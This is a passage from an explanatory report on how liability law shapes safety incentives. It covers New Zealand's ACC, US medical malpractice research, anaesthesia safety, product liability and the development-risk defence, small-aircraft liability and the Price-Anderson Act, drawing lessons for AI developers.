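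ACC also uses claims to look for hazards in medical care. Until 2005, patients injured by treatment generally had to show either a medical error or a rare and severe complication. Parliament then removed the need to find an error, partly so that doctors would be more willing to help with claims. If claims suggest a danger to the public, ACC must tell the authority responsible for patient safety. In 2015, after patients petitioned Parliament, ACC published an analysis of nine years of claims for injuries from surgical mesh, a material that surgeons implant to support weakened tissue. Regulators restricted several uses of mesh at the end of 2017. A fund for AI harm could collect similar records across many developers, but like vaccine surveillance, it would detect hazards only after some people had been injured.

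### From drivers to companies

Hager argues that liability most affects activities people pursue for money, which most driving is not. Reckless drivers also risk their own lives, whereas a company's products seldom injure its managers. Liability may therefore be a larger part of a company's incentive to be careful than of a driver's, and removing it could do more damage than the road studies suggest. Regulators can replace some of the lost incentive, as they may have done for American vaccines.

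Companies can also calculate the return on safety spending more precisely than individual drivers can. Suppose a delivery firm's 10,000 vans injure 100 people a year, at an average loss of $50,000, and that $300,000 of training would prevent ten of those injuries. A liable firm would pay for the training because it would save $500,000 in damages. If a flat-rate fund compensated the victims, the training would save the firm nothing. A single driver with the same risk would save $50 in expected damages for $30 of training, but would probably never work that out.

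An AI developer could do this calculation for frequent, minor failures, but not for a flaw it has never looked for. The road studies are little help here because they measure how carefully people drive, not whether anyone pays to investigate an unknown danger. Economists have struggled to detect an effect of a few per cent even with tens of thousands of road deaths a year to count, and there will be no comparable record of rare AI catastrophes to show whether liability is working.

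## Medical negligence

There is more evidence on medical negligence than on any other area of negligence law. American states have changed the rules for suing doctors many times, usually to make suits rarer or cheaper. Hospitals record how they treat patients and what happens to them, so researchers can measure doctors' precautions as well as the injuries. Doctors also resemble AI developers more than drivers do, because they are specialists selling a service that the people at risk cannot easily check.

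### Proving a claim

According to Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, a patient must prove four things: that the doctor had a duty to treat the patient, that the doctor fell short of professional standards, that this failure caused an injury, and that a court can award damages for the injury.

In most negligence cases, an industry's usual practice is only evidence of due care. In 1932 Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, although few tugs carried them at the time. Medicine is the main exception. Judges and jurors cannot easily work out whether a scan was worth doing, so courts generally ask what competent doctors in the same specialty do, and each side calls doctors to testify about it. Washington's Supreme Court broke with this approach in 1974,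 but few other courts followed. The court held eye doctors negligent for not testing a young patient for glaucoma, although the specialty did not routinely test people under 40.

A standard based on custom gives a doctor little reward for inventing a precaution. Suppose customary care leaves a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $2m injury, and a new monitor costing $50 per patient would eliminate that risk. The monitor would prevent $200 of expected harm per patient. A strictly liable doctor would buy it, but a doctor who follows custom would not owe damages for the injury and so saves no money by preventing it. If the new method hurts someone, the doctor also loses the defense of having followed custom. A custom standard for AI would similarly reward a developer for matching its rivals' tests but not for devising better ones.

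Some states have changed the standard of care, for example by judging doctors against national instead of local practice. Frakes and Jena (2014) studied such changes in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* According to Courtemanche and Garuccio's summary, higher standards reduced injuries to mothers and preventable complications in areas where care had been poor, but had no detectable effect where it was already good. This is what we would expect if negligence law brings the worst performers up to customary practice but doesn't improve care beyond it.

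Equipment makers can still profit from a new precaution if doctors want to buy it. Galasso and Luo found in *Tort Reform and Innovation* that inventors patented fewer medical devices after states limited doctors' liability. Not all of these devices would have made treatment safer, but the result suggests that liability creates some demand for new technology even when courts judge doctors by customary practice.

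### How few injuries lead to claims

The Harvard Medical Practice Study, published in 1991, compared malpractice claims with the records of about 30,000 patients treated in New York hospitals in 1984. Medical reviewers judged that negligence had injured 280 of them. Only eight of the 280 had made a claim, or about 1.5% once the researchers weighted the sample to represent the state. Most of the claims they found came from patients whom the reviewers judged not to have been injured by negligence. The reviewers worked from written records and could have misjudged individual cases, but not enough of them to explain so large a gap.

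Nora Freeman Engstrom wrote in 2015 in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, that only about 2% of negligently injured patients sue and that one in six valid claims receives nothing. At those rates, a precaution that prevents $5,000 of expected negligent harm saves only about $83 in expected damages. Doctors seldom receive even that saving, because insurers usually pay the damages and set premiums by specialty and area instead of by each doctor's own claims.

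Doctors fear lawsuits even when they are insured. *First Do No Harm?* (Currie and MacLeod, 2006) points to the time, distress and damage to reputation that a suit causes, none of which insurance covers. A federal database that hospitals can search also records any payment made on a doctor's behalf. In surveys between 2016 and 2022, 31% of American doctors said they had been sued at some point, although more than 70% of the suits had ended without a payment.

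### What happened when liability fell

The US military's health system allows an unusually clear comparison between patients who can sue and patients who cannot. Active-duty personnel cannot sue over treatment by military doctors on a base, but their families and military retirees can. Everyone can sue over treatment at a civilian hospital. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, compared active-duty patients treated on and off base, and used the other patients to control for general differences between military and civilian hospitals. They also studied closures of base hospitals, which moved active-duty patients to places where they could sue.

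Both methods showed that patients who could not sue received about 5% less inpatient care, measured by spending. *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), NBER's summary of the study, reports that they had 22% less diagnostic testing. The study covered nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013. Frakes and Gruber found no sign that patients who could not sue died or returned to hospital more often. The threat of a suit therefore seems to make doctors order too many tests. However, military doctors are more likely to be on a salary, and soldiers are healthier than most patients, so the effect could differ elsewhere.

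Currie and MacLeod found evidence of too little care when liability fell. They used American birth certificates from 1989 to 2001 to study several changes in state law. One capped non-economic damages, which compensate for losses such as pain and suffering. Another limited joint and several liability, which lets a patient collect the whole award from any one of several defendants, such as the hospital. After this change, only a defendant with at least half the blame could owe the full amount, so doctors and hospitals paid less for one another's mistakes.

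| Change in the law | Caesarean sections | Preventable complications |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on non-economic damages | About 5% more | 6% more |
| Limit on joint and several liability | About 7% fewer | 13% fewer |

Neither reform affected the baby's condition immediately after birth or complications that doctors cannot prevent, such as a baby in the breech position. Currie and MacLeod think doctors were performing some unnecessary caesareans because these paid about twice as much as normal deliveries, and did so more readily when they were less afraid of being sued. Making each defendant liable for its own mistakes had the opposite effect. An AI accident can also involve several companies, so how a law divides damages between them could matter as much as the total amount.

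The timing supports their account. Doctors changed their behaviour before courts struck caps down, but not before new caps took effect. They had reason to act before a cap was struck down, because afterwards it would not protect them from claims over treatment they had already given. But the results for caps depended on analysing the other reforms at the same time, and later research is divided. Courtemanche and Garuccio counted ten findings that liability reforms increased caesareans and similar procedures, ten that they reduced them, and thirty that showed no clear effect.

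Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black compared hospital safety in five states that introduced caps on non-economic damages between 2003 and 2005, including Texas and Florida, with safety in 26 states that made no such change. They used 22 measures of preventable harm, such as infections and objects left inside patients after surgery. *The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses* (Needleman, 2022) reports that preventable harm rose by 16% after the caps, while malpractice payments per doctor fell by 31%.

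The increase in errors was gradual, and Zabinski and Black found no rise in deaths. According to Relias Media, the increase included both errors that often lead to lawsuits and errors that seldom do. This pattern is consistent with hospitals slowly cutting back on general safety work. But only five states adopted caps, the measures came from billing records, and Zabinski and Black accept that some other change in those states could have caused the increase.

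Researchers disagree about how much weight Zabinski and Black's study deserves. In a 2020 review of 37 studies, Michelle Mello and colleagues concluded that most found no significant link between liability and better care. Needleman, who favours raising California's cap, replies that many of those studies were too small to detect one. Courtemanche and Garuccio, whose work a hospital association funded, conclude that caps generally do not harm patients. But several of the findings they rely on concern deaths, which did not rise in Zabinski and Black's study either. On balance, caps probably lead to more non-fatal errors, though the size of the increase is uncertain.

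A cap resembles a compensation schedule that is too low for the worst injuries, because it cuts only large awards. California's cap stayed at $250,000 from 1975 until at least 2021. Adjusted for inflation, it would have been $1.257m by then. A full schedule of non-economic damages could set higher amounts for worse injuries, but a review for MedPAC, which advises Congress on Medicare, listed such schedules among the less tested reforms.

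### Precautions that are easy to prove

Liability can lead doctors to order too many tests and still prevent errors, because it affects the kind of care they take as well as the amount. People who expect to be sued favour precautions that leave a clear record, as Shavell's example of redundant tests suggested. Schlanger (2006), in *Second Best Damage Action Deterrence*, notes that doctors may spend more time writing notes for the same reason, and that documents are more likely than testimony to end a case before trial.

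The same reasoning applies to organisations. In one of Schlanger's examples, a hospital could reduce injuries with a computerised system for following up patients, or spend the money on training its junior doctors. If patients usually sue the doctors, the hospital may choose the training because it will impress a jury, even if the computer system would prevent more harm. A firm that is not liable for its contractors may avoid supervising them, since supervision could persuade a court to hold the firm responsible. Schlanger adds that defendants prefer to cause harm that is hard to trace, and have reason not to tell victims where an injury came from.

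Precautions that a defendant can prove it took are often good ones. A safety switch may prevent more accidents than a promise to pay attention, and good notes help the next doctor. Care that a defendant cannot prove still prevents accidents, and therefore claims. But an AI developer would find it easier to defend a standard test with a recorded score than months of open-ended searching that found nothing.

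### How anaesthetists learned from lawsuits

In the early 1980s, about two in every 10,000 American patients who had an anaesthetic died, according to *Medical Economics*, often because doctors could not reliably measure breathing or pulse. Anaesthetists made up 3% of insured doctors but accounted for 11% of the money paid for injuries, according to Cheney's *The American Society of Anesthesiologists Closed Claims Project* (1999). Their average premium rose sharply to $18,112 in 1985.

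Harvard's teaching hospitals owned their malpractice insurer, so they had a direct interest in reducing claims. Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues (1987), in *From the Literature*, describe how the insurer's questions led a committee from nine anaesthesia departments to examine past claims and incidents. The committee concluded that monitoring patients more closely would prevent many of the accidents. From 1985 Harvard required an anaesthetist to stay in the room throughout an operation, check blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and monitor breathing and circulation continuously.

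The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted national monitoring standards in 1986. Eichhorn (2020), in *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety*, calls them the first detailed, minute-to-minute requirements for daily practice in modern health care. The profession had in effect raised its own customary standard of care, so an anaesthetist who ignored the requirements would find it much harder to defend a claim.

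The society was also studying claims on a larger scale. Insurers opened their files on finished cases, and a practising anaesthetist read each file and recorded the clinical details (*Closed Claims Study Seeks Data*, Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF), 1986). Members of the profession had helped to set up APSF in 1985. An individual anaesthetist might see a given kind of disaster once in a career, but the files brought together cases from many hospitals.

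Breathing problems accounted for about a third of the first 1,541 claims, and 85% of those patients died or suffered brain damage. In most of these cases, the patient received too little air, or the doctor put the breathing tube into the gullet instead of the windpipe or struggled to insert it. New devices could catch many of these failures in time. A pulse oximeter measures oxygen in the blood. A capnograph measures carbon dioxide in the breath, and a reading near zero can show that the tube is in the wrong place. According to OpenAnesthesia, the society made pulse oximetry part of its standards in 1989 and added carbon dioxide monitoring soon afterwards.

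The malpractice claims also helped to reveal a rare danger that few doctors had recognised. Of the first 900 claims, 14 involved healthy patients whose hearts had suddenly stopped during spinal anaesthesia. A hospital that had seen only one such case would probably have treated it as a freak event. But claims are a slow source of information, since the average malpractice payment in the federal database comes six years after the injury.

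Anaesthesia became safer, though estimates of the improvement vary. The Institute of Medicine put the death rate in the late 1990s at one in 200,000 to 300,000. Robert Lagasse argued in 2002 that such figures were too optimistic and found about one death in 13,000 in his own hospital data. APSF (2001) reported that insurers' records showed fewer claims for death and brain damage in the 1990s than in earlier decades, and fewer and smaller payments.

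Premiums responded quickly. Three insurers charged anaesthetists five times their lowest rate for any doctor in the mid-1980s, but only 3 to 3.5 times the lowest rate by 1989, according to APSF's *Anesthesiologists’ Malpractice Premiums Declining*. Harvard's anaesthetists paid 33% less in 1989 than in 1988, partly because premiums fell for every specialty there. Insurers rated the specialty as a whole, so each anaesthetist gained when colleagues became safer. The professional society therefore had a strong reason to improve safety, even though individual anaesthetists received no discount for being careful.

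### How much of the improvement came from liability

High malpractice premiums helped to start the work on anesthesia safety, and lawsuits supplied much of the data, but some of the research came first. In 1978 Jeffrey Cooper and colleagues published a study of 359 preventable incidents, many of which had done no lasting harm, using interviews with hospital staff. *The Evolution of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Movement in America* (2021) describes a small group of leaders, including Ellison Pierce, who responded to a safety crisis as well as an insurance crisis. Other specialties faced the same negligence law and high premiums but did not improve as much, so liability alone cannot explain the improvement in anesthesia.

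Technology made the precautions practical, but its own effect is hard to measure. A randomised trial of pulse oximetry with about 20,000 patients found that it helped doctors notice low oxygen but did not clearly reduce deaths or serious complications. Testing its effect on the most serious outcomes would have required at least 500,000 patients, according to figures in APSF's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*. OpenAnesthesia adds that better training and safer drugs may also have contributed.

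Even Harvard had too few accidents to show whether the new standards reduced them. Eichhorn reported in 1989 that anaesthesia had caused ten serious accidents among 757,000 relatively healthy patients before the standards, and one among 244,000 afterwards. The old rate would have produced about three accidents in the second group, so the fall could have been due to chance.

Liability was probably the main reason the work was started and funded. The work succeeded because insurers shared their files and the profession was willing to study them. But Engstrom notes that many experts think fear of lawsuits leads people to hide mistakes. AI developers might likewise settle claims in secret, which would prevent outsiders from looking for patterns.

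### Birth-injury funds in Virginia and Florida

Virginia in 1987 and Florida in 1988 replaced negligence suits with no-fault compensation for certain severe birth injuries, at a time when obstetricians were struggling to find affordable insurance. The states' funds pay for the lifelong care of babies who suffer severe brain or spinal cord damage because of a lack of oxygen or a physical injury during birth. Families who qualify generally cannot sue unless the harm was deliberate or the misconduct extreme.

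Doctors who participate in no-fault schemes for birth injuries pay a flat levy, which Florida set at $5,000 a year. Florida also charged hospitals $50 per birth. Obstetricians still have a legal reason to be careful, because patients can sue for negligence over most other birth injuries, and many of the precautions that prevent those injuries also prevent the ones the schemes cover.

The funds removed some of the most expensive claims from the courts but did not end litigation over severe birth injuries. Florida families could still sue if their doctor had not joined the scheme, or if nobody had told them about it before the birth despite having time to do so. Lawyers also argued over whether a baby's injury met the scheme's narrow definition. David Studdert and colleagues found that many severe birth injury cases were still reaching the courts after the Florida fund's first decade.

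A no-fault fund collects less information about errors than a lawsuit, because it only has to decide whether an injury qualifies. In a lawsuit, the family's lawyers can demand internal records and question staff under oath. Doctors may speak more openly when nobody has to prove fault, as New Zealand's parliament hoped when it changed the rules for treatment injuries. Both American states also send claims to health regulators, who can investigate substandard care. But deciding whether to discipline one doctor is a different job from comparing hundreds of files, as anaesthetists have done.

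The funds' records cannot show whether births became safer or more dangerous. So few babies qualify each year that even a large change in the number of injuries could be due to chance, and obstetric practice was changing across the country over the same period.

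## Strict product liability

When a scanner or an implant injures a patient, the manufacturer may be liable as well as the doctor. The law on harm from defective goods is called product liability, and lawyers often describe it as strict. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) quote the standard American summary, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, under which a business that sells a defective product is liable for the harm the defect causes. But to decide whether a product was defective, a court often has to ask whether the manufacturer made reasonable choices.

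### Three kinds of defect

American law is fully strict only for manufacturing defects, not for defects in design or warnings. A product has a manufacturing defect if it differs from its intended design, as when a car leaves the factory with a cracked brake cable. The manufacturer pays for the resulting harm no matter how good its quality control was.

A design defect affects every unit. The injured person normally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable danger. Ben-Shahar (2005), in *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products*, therefore describes design liability as generally fault-based. The court weighs the cost of a safer design against the harm it would have prevented, much as in Learned Hand's formula. Page, in *Generic Product Risks*, argued for strict liability for design defects too, but most American courts still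 ask whether the design was reasonable. Liability for warnings similarly depends on whether the manufacturer gave reasonable ones.

Copies of software are normally identical, so a flaw an AI system acquires in training is present in every copy. Someone harmed by it would usually have to argue that the design or the warnings were defective. In the United States, strict product liability would therefore often give an AI developer much the same incentives as negligence.

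### Dangers that nobody could have discovered

The development-risk defence, which American lawyers call the state-of-the-art defence, excuses a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the danger when it sold the product. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive keeps Europe's version of this defence, which depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. A manufacturer therefore cannot escape liability just because it did not know about the danger.

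Some American courts reject the defence and judge products by hindsight, using everything known by the time of the trial. New Jersey's highest court did so in 1982 in *Beshada*, a case against Johns-Manville and other asbestos companies. It reasoned that leaving the victims without compensation would be unfair. Ben-Shahar adds that even courts that don't openly use hindsight are influenced by what they learn at trial about a product's shortcomings.

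The defence can change whether safety research is worth paying for. Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance of containing a hidden flaw that would cause $500m of harm, so the expected harm is $5m. A $1m study would reveal the flaw and repairing it would cost $20m, so the study and any repair cost $1.2m on average.

| Rule | Developer's expected cost without the study | With the study | Does the study pay? |
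|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight, with no defence | $5m | $1.2m | Yes |
| Defence if the developer did not know of the flaw | $0 | $1.2m | No |
| Defence if nobody could have known, when existing methods would reveal the flaw | $5m | $1.2m | Yes |
| Defence if nobody could have known, when only a new method would reveal the flaw | $0 | $1.2m | No |

A defence that depends on the most advanced knowledge gives a developer good reason to run every worthwhile test that already exists, but no reason to invent a better one. It may even discourage the developer from publishing a new test, because neither the developer nor its rivals could then argue that the flaws the test detects were undiscoverable. A developer can't be sure how a court will rule. In the example, the study is worth its cost if the developer thinks the court is more than 24% likely to reject the defence.

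Hindsight liability has limits too. A developer with only $100m in assets would expect to lose $1m without the study, so it would skip the study even under hindsight liability. And if no affordable research could have revealed a danger, liability for it cannot lead anyone to prevent it, and can only raise the product's price or keep the product off the market. It is hard for a court to tell such dangers apart from those that a more determined search would have found.

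### Why a manufacturer may not want to know

In a 1998 article, Ben-Shahar examined the use of hindsight in product liability. He groups the article with earlier studies of liability for products that seemed safe at launch. Together, these works show that such liability can undermine one of its own aims, getting safer products onto the market and keeping them there. Judging a manufacturer in hindsight makes a fault-based rule strict for dangers the manufacturer did not anticipate, because reasonable conduct at the time of sale is no longer a defense.

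His 2005 paper applies this to products already in use. A manufacturer learns by chance that its product may be harmful, and can study the danger, withdraw the product or keep selling it. Withdrawal prevents future injuries but alerts earlier users, some of whom would not otherwise have sued, and may even attract claims over injuries that had another cause. Nobody had sued Bayer over its cholesterol drug Baycol before the company recalled it, but close to 15,000 lawsuits followed within a year. American common law imposes no duty to recall an unsafe product, so a manufacturer cannot escape liability by showing that it met such a duty.

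Suppose a developer sees a 50% chance that a system it has sold for years is harmful. If it is, further sales will cause $30m of harm. Withdrawing the system would cost $10m in lost value. Without more information, society does best if the developer withdraws it. A test that showed for certain whether the system is harmful would be worth $5m to society, because half the time it would avoid an unnecessary withdrawal.

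Now suppose withdrawing the system would also prompt $25m of claims from earlier users who would otherwise never have sued. Withdrawal would then cost the developer $35m, while continuing to sell the system would cost it at most $30m in damages. The developer would keep selling even if the test confirmed the flaw, so it has no reason to pay for the test.

Ben-Shahar recommends limiting liability after a recall, perhaps substantially, for example through rules on what evidence a jury may hear. This would also block some genuine claims. Courts could instead penalise companies that keep selling after a warning, but his model assumes that courts cannot verify what a manufacturer knew. Internal messages and test records might sometimes prove what an AI developer knew. The problem is also smaller for a catastrophe, which victims would notice without a recall.

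### Research spending and safety inventions

Manufacturers can respond to liability by making their products safer or making fewer of them. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s. At the average level of liability costs, liability raised the ratio of research and development spending to the size of the firm's business by 15%. Liability increased this spending at low and moderate costs but reduced it at very high ones. The effect was stronger for research on products than for research on manufacturing processes, as one would expect if companies were worried about lawsuits over product design.

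The comparison does not prove that liability caused the extra research. Some industries may launch more new products, which would raise both their research budgets and their liability costs. Viscusi and Moore also did not measure how much of the research was about safety.

*Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) measured safety inventions after a change in fear of accidents rather than in the law. In October 2009, American regulators disclosed that a Los Angeles hospital had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during CT scans. The New York Times then published more than 20 articles on the dangers of medical radiation.

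Galasso and Luo compared patenting from 2005 to 2015 in eight categories for controlling or reducing radiation with patenting in 132 other categories for the same kinds of device. Patenting in these eight categories rose by about 110% relative to the others. Comparisons with other medical devices gave smaller increases of between 36% and 87%. Applications to sell new radiation devices also rose by about 30% relative to other devices, although this estimate is less certain.

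Manufacturers not involved in the accidents also responded. Some new features were simple, such as alerts for excessive doses. Others relied on an old technique for constructing images with much less radiation, which the industry had shelved because it was slower and produced poorer pictures. Hospitals became more likely to replace their CT scanners, so safety became a selling point. The regulator had found that the companies whose scanners were involved had broken none of its rules.

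The study shows how quickly companies can find safer designs once safety is profitable. Galasso and Luo had earlier found that device patents fell when states limited doctors' liability, which suggests that liability sometimes creates a similar incentive. Their model predicts that greater concern about risk will increase innovation overall if products are much less safe than technology allows. If products are already close to that limit, greater concern will mainly discourage riskier products.

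### When suppliers leave

Liability had the opposite effect on medical implants. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products began to fail. Patients then sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied the polymer. Similar lawsuits followed over the silicone in breast implants, and large suppliers began to withdraw from the whole implant market.

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared patents for implants with those for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They excluded jaw and breast implants, which had caused the lawsuits. Implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices. It also fell at American firms relative to foreign ones, which could more easily buy materials abroad, so a general loss of demand for implants is an unlikely explanation. Galasso and Luo estimated the cost of the missing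 devices at $4.1bn a year or more, without subtracting any benefit from fewer product failures.

The suppliers' own patenting did not fall, because implants were a small part of their business. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no role in designing or making the implant. Implant patenting recovered four to five years later, although Galasso and Luo do not treat the recovery as a precise measure of the law's effect.

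A later study, Galasso and Luo's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found a narrower effect. Leading device companies, including those that nobody had sued, introduced fewer new products in categories that had attracted lawsuits. They did not cut back in other categories, and their patenting did not slow.

Liability is most likely to encourage safer designs when the costs are moderate and predictable and the company paying them can make the design much safer. It is most likely to drive companies away when they cannot predict the harm or do much about it, and earn little from the product. Galasso and Luo add that suppliers have more to fear when their customers are small firms that may go bankrupt, and suggest that AI and robotics could have this problem. A cloud computing company might refuse to serve AI start-ups if courts made it pay for harm it couldn't prevent. Unlike DuPont,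 the developer of a general-purpose model can test and change the component that causes the harm.

### Small aircraft after 1994

Product liability can also change how customers behave, and it can make an activity more dangerous if it prices safer new products out of the market. Before 1994, people could sue American manufacturers over any small plane they had ever built, and some planes from the 1930s were still flying. *Strict Product Liability and Safety* (Nelson and Drews, 2008) reports that liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, and estimates that this cut sales of new aircraft by 90%. The recession of the early 1980s probably also reduced sales, so liability may not explain the whole fall. Owners kept older planes in use, which raised the accident rate by 25% to 35%.

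Congress responded with the *General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994*, which ended manufacturers' liability for most accidents in planes more than 18 years old with fewer than 20 seats. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the age limit to study how pilots and owners behave. A manufacturer cannot redesign a plane it sold 18 years ago, so if accidents change when its liability ends, the likely reason is that pilots or owners changed their behavior.

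The chance of an accident fell by about 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's summary in *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013). In a 2008 working paper, Helland and Tabarrok estimated a fall of about 11% from a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003. They found a similar fall among planes that reached the age limit after the law passed. When they ran the same test as if the law had passed in 1987, they found no fall in accidents. A narrower comparison of planes aged 17 and 19 suggested a fall of about 15%, but this could have been due to chance.

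Pilots took more care in some ways, such as wearing seat belts and filing flight plans. Owners retired old planes sooner, and the share of flying done at night fell by about two-thirds. The study measured accidents per plane, not per hour in the air. Tabarrok attributes most of the improvement to modest changes in how much people flew and what kind of flying they did. The law therefore seems to have reduced the amount of flying as well as making pilots more careful.

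Tabarrok notes that when pilots lost the right to sue a manufacturer, pilots and owners also bore more of the liability. Some may have become more careful because an injured passenger could now sue only them. Losing the right to sue might seem unlikely on its own to affect pilots who were already risking their lives. Hager raised a similar doubt about drivers in Quebec.

Like the rise in coal mining deaths under workers' compensation, the finding suggests that safety may improve when people who control a danger bear part of the loss. A business that supervises an AI system has such control, but a pedestrian injured by the system does not, so the finding does not justify denying the pedestrian compensation.

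Congress also treated bystanders differently, letting anyone who was not aboard the plane keep the right to sue the manufacturer, however old the plane is. Helland and Tabarrok's results therefore can't show what would happen if bystanders lost that right.

The results also don't show how the Act affected the design of new planes. Manufacturers still face 18 years of liability for each plane, and at 5% interest a dollar of damages due 18 years from now is worth about 42 cents today. They lose the Act's protection if they knowingly hid required safety information from the aviation regulator and this contributed to the harm. As with vaccines, this exception gives manufacturers a reason to disclose dangers they know about, but not to look for others.

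### Customers and bystanders

According to Hylton (2013), Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the case for product liability is weak for many widely sold products, because customers already avoid products they know to be dangerous, regulators require many precautions, and lawsuits are expensive. John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*. Polinsky and Shavell's argument is about customers, however. Daughety and Reinganum's *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (2015) reports Polinsky and Shavell's view that the law should make firms liable only for harm to third parties.

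Suppose a $2m repair would prevent $1m of expected harm to an AI system's customers and $4m to bystanders. Even customers who fully understood the danger would pay at most $1m more for the repaired system, so a developer that wasn't liable to bystanders would lose money on the repair and leave the flaw in place. If the developer were liable to bystanders, the repair would also save it $4m in expected damages and be worth making.

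Customers are often poorly informed, which weakens market pressure even when they are the ones at risk. In a 2002 survey, only 3% of patients believed that CT scans could increase the risk of cancer. In a 2010 survey, after publicity over radiation overdoses, 25% did. Demand for safer scanners rose only after patients had received dangerous doses. Customers can't reward a developer for removing a flaw that nobody has discovered. At best, they can pay more for a system that has passed tests they trust. *Managing Medical Device Liability Through Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2023) also points out that safety features differ in how much customers will pay for them and how well they protect the manufacturer from lawsuits.

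Harm to bystanders can still affect what customers are willing to pay if the customers are liable for it. A delivery company that has to compensate pedestrians will pay more for an AI driving system that hits fewer of them, but only if it has enough money to pay the damages. According to Galasso and Luo's summary, Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier found in 2005 that making the manufacturer pay whatever the customer cannot may be the best rule in some circumstances. When customers differ from one another or know things the manufacturer does not, it may be better to hold only the customer liable. One reason is that a manufacturer that can't tell careful customers from careless ones has to charge them all the same price, so the careful ones pay for harm the others cause.

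In a catastrophe, most victims would probably be bystanders, and few businesses using the AI system could pay for the damage. The developer would then have little reason to prevent the catastrophe unless the law made the developer liable to those bystanders.

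## Nuclear accident liability

A company that is liable to bystanders may be unable to pay them. Congress addressed this problem for nuclear accidents in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. The Act makes reactor operators liable to the public, requires them to carry insurance, shares large losses across the industry and caps total liability. Several recent proposals for AI borrow from it.

### How the Price-Anderson Act works

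In the 1950s, companies hesitated to build reactors because they did not know how much they might owe after an accident. According to the Department of Energy (2021), Congress feared that private industry would withdraw from nuclear power. It therefore designed the Price-Anderson Act to guarantee money for victims and to limit what the industry could owe. Congress has extended the Act several times, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, can now add new ones to the scheme until the end of 2065.

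Under a rule called channelling, a reactor's owner bears all the liability to the public, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must give up most of its legal defences, so victims do not have to prove negligence. Victims cannot claim on their own insurance, because all American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents (Congressional Research Service, *Price-Anderson Act*, 2025).

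Compensation comes from two layers of funding. For the first, each site must carry $500m of private liability insurance, the most that insurers will sell. The only seller is American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1m in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

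If the damage exceeds $500m, the operators of all large reactors share the excess equally, whoever caused the accident. They pay nothing into this second layer until then. Each operator owes up to $158m per reactor, plus a surcharge of up to 5% if a court finds that the money may run out. The United States has 94 licensed reactors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026), and one closed reactor in California still takes part, which brings the total to 95.

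To deal with operators that might be judgment-proof, the Code of Federal Regulations also requires each operator to show every year that it could pay its share, for example with a bond, a letter of credit or enough cash flow. If an operator fails to pay after an accident, the NRC can pay on its behalf, place a lien on its property and eventually suspend its licence.

### Who would pay for a $5bn and a $100bn accident

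The table applies these rules to an accident at a single reactor.

| | $5bn accident | $100bn accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurers | $0.5bn | $0.5bn |
| Operators of all 95 reactors | $4.5bn | $15.8bn |
| Left for Congress to decide | $0 | $83.7bn |
| Cost per reactor | $47.4m | $165.9m |

Operators owe at most $24.7m per reactor a year, so they would take two years to pay for the smaller accident and seven for the larger one. The annual limit protects their finances but could delay compensation for victims.

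The industry and its insurers would cover about 16% of the $100bn. Congress has promised to consider further relief, but the Act does not specify who would fund it. A loss of this size is realistic, since the Fukushima disaster of 2011, in which three Japanese reactors released radiation, has caused more than $90bn of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar accident at three American reactors would have a higher cap of $47.8bn, which is still about half of the damage from Fukushima.

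### What the cap and the shared payment do to incentives

Suppose a $1m repair at one reactor would remove a 0.1% chance of a $5bn accident. The repair would prevent $5m of expected harm and save the operators of all 95 reactors a combined $4.5m in expected payments, but the reactor's own operator would save only about $47,000. Its own liability would not justify the repair, but the rest of the industry would gain from making sure the operator made it.

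Each operator has a financial stake in the others' safety, and so has the same reason to watch them as the relatives in an 'aqila. A shared fund also gives the industry a reason to look for flaws common to many reactors, because every operator would benefit from learning about them.

The cap limits what even a well-organised industry would spend on safety. If a repair removed a 0.1% chance of a $100bn accident, it would prevent $100m of expected harm but save the operators and insurers only $16.3m. A repair costing $20m would therefore be well worth making for society, but the industry would lose money on it. As with Shavell's extra concrete shell, a containment building that cut the damage from $100bn to $20bn would save the operators nothing in liability, because both amounts exceed the cap.

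Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy, because operators neither pay for harm above it nor buy insurance against that harm. Supporters reply that the scheme gives victims a more certain source of money than an ordinary lawsuit would. Both are right, because the scheme improves compensation while greatly reducing what the responsible company stands to lose. For example, under ordinary strict liability without insurance, an operator with $10bn in assets that causes a $100bn accident could lose all $10bn, and victims could collect no more than that. Under the Act, victims can collect $16.3bn, but the operator's own share is only $165.9m per reactor.

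Operators have other reasons to prevent a meltdown. They would lose the reactor and its earnings, and would have to pay for a clean-up that could cost more than their insurance covers. These losses make operators careful about anything that could destroy the plant, but give them much less reason to pay for measures that only limit harm outside it.

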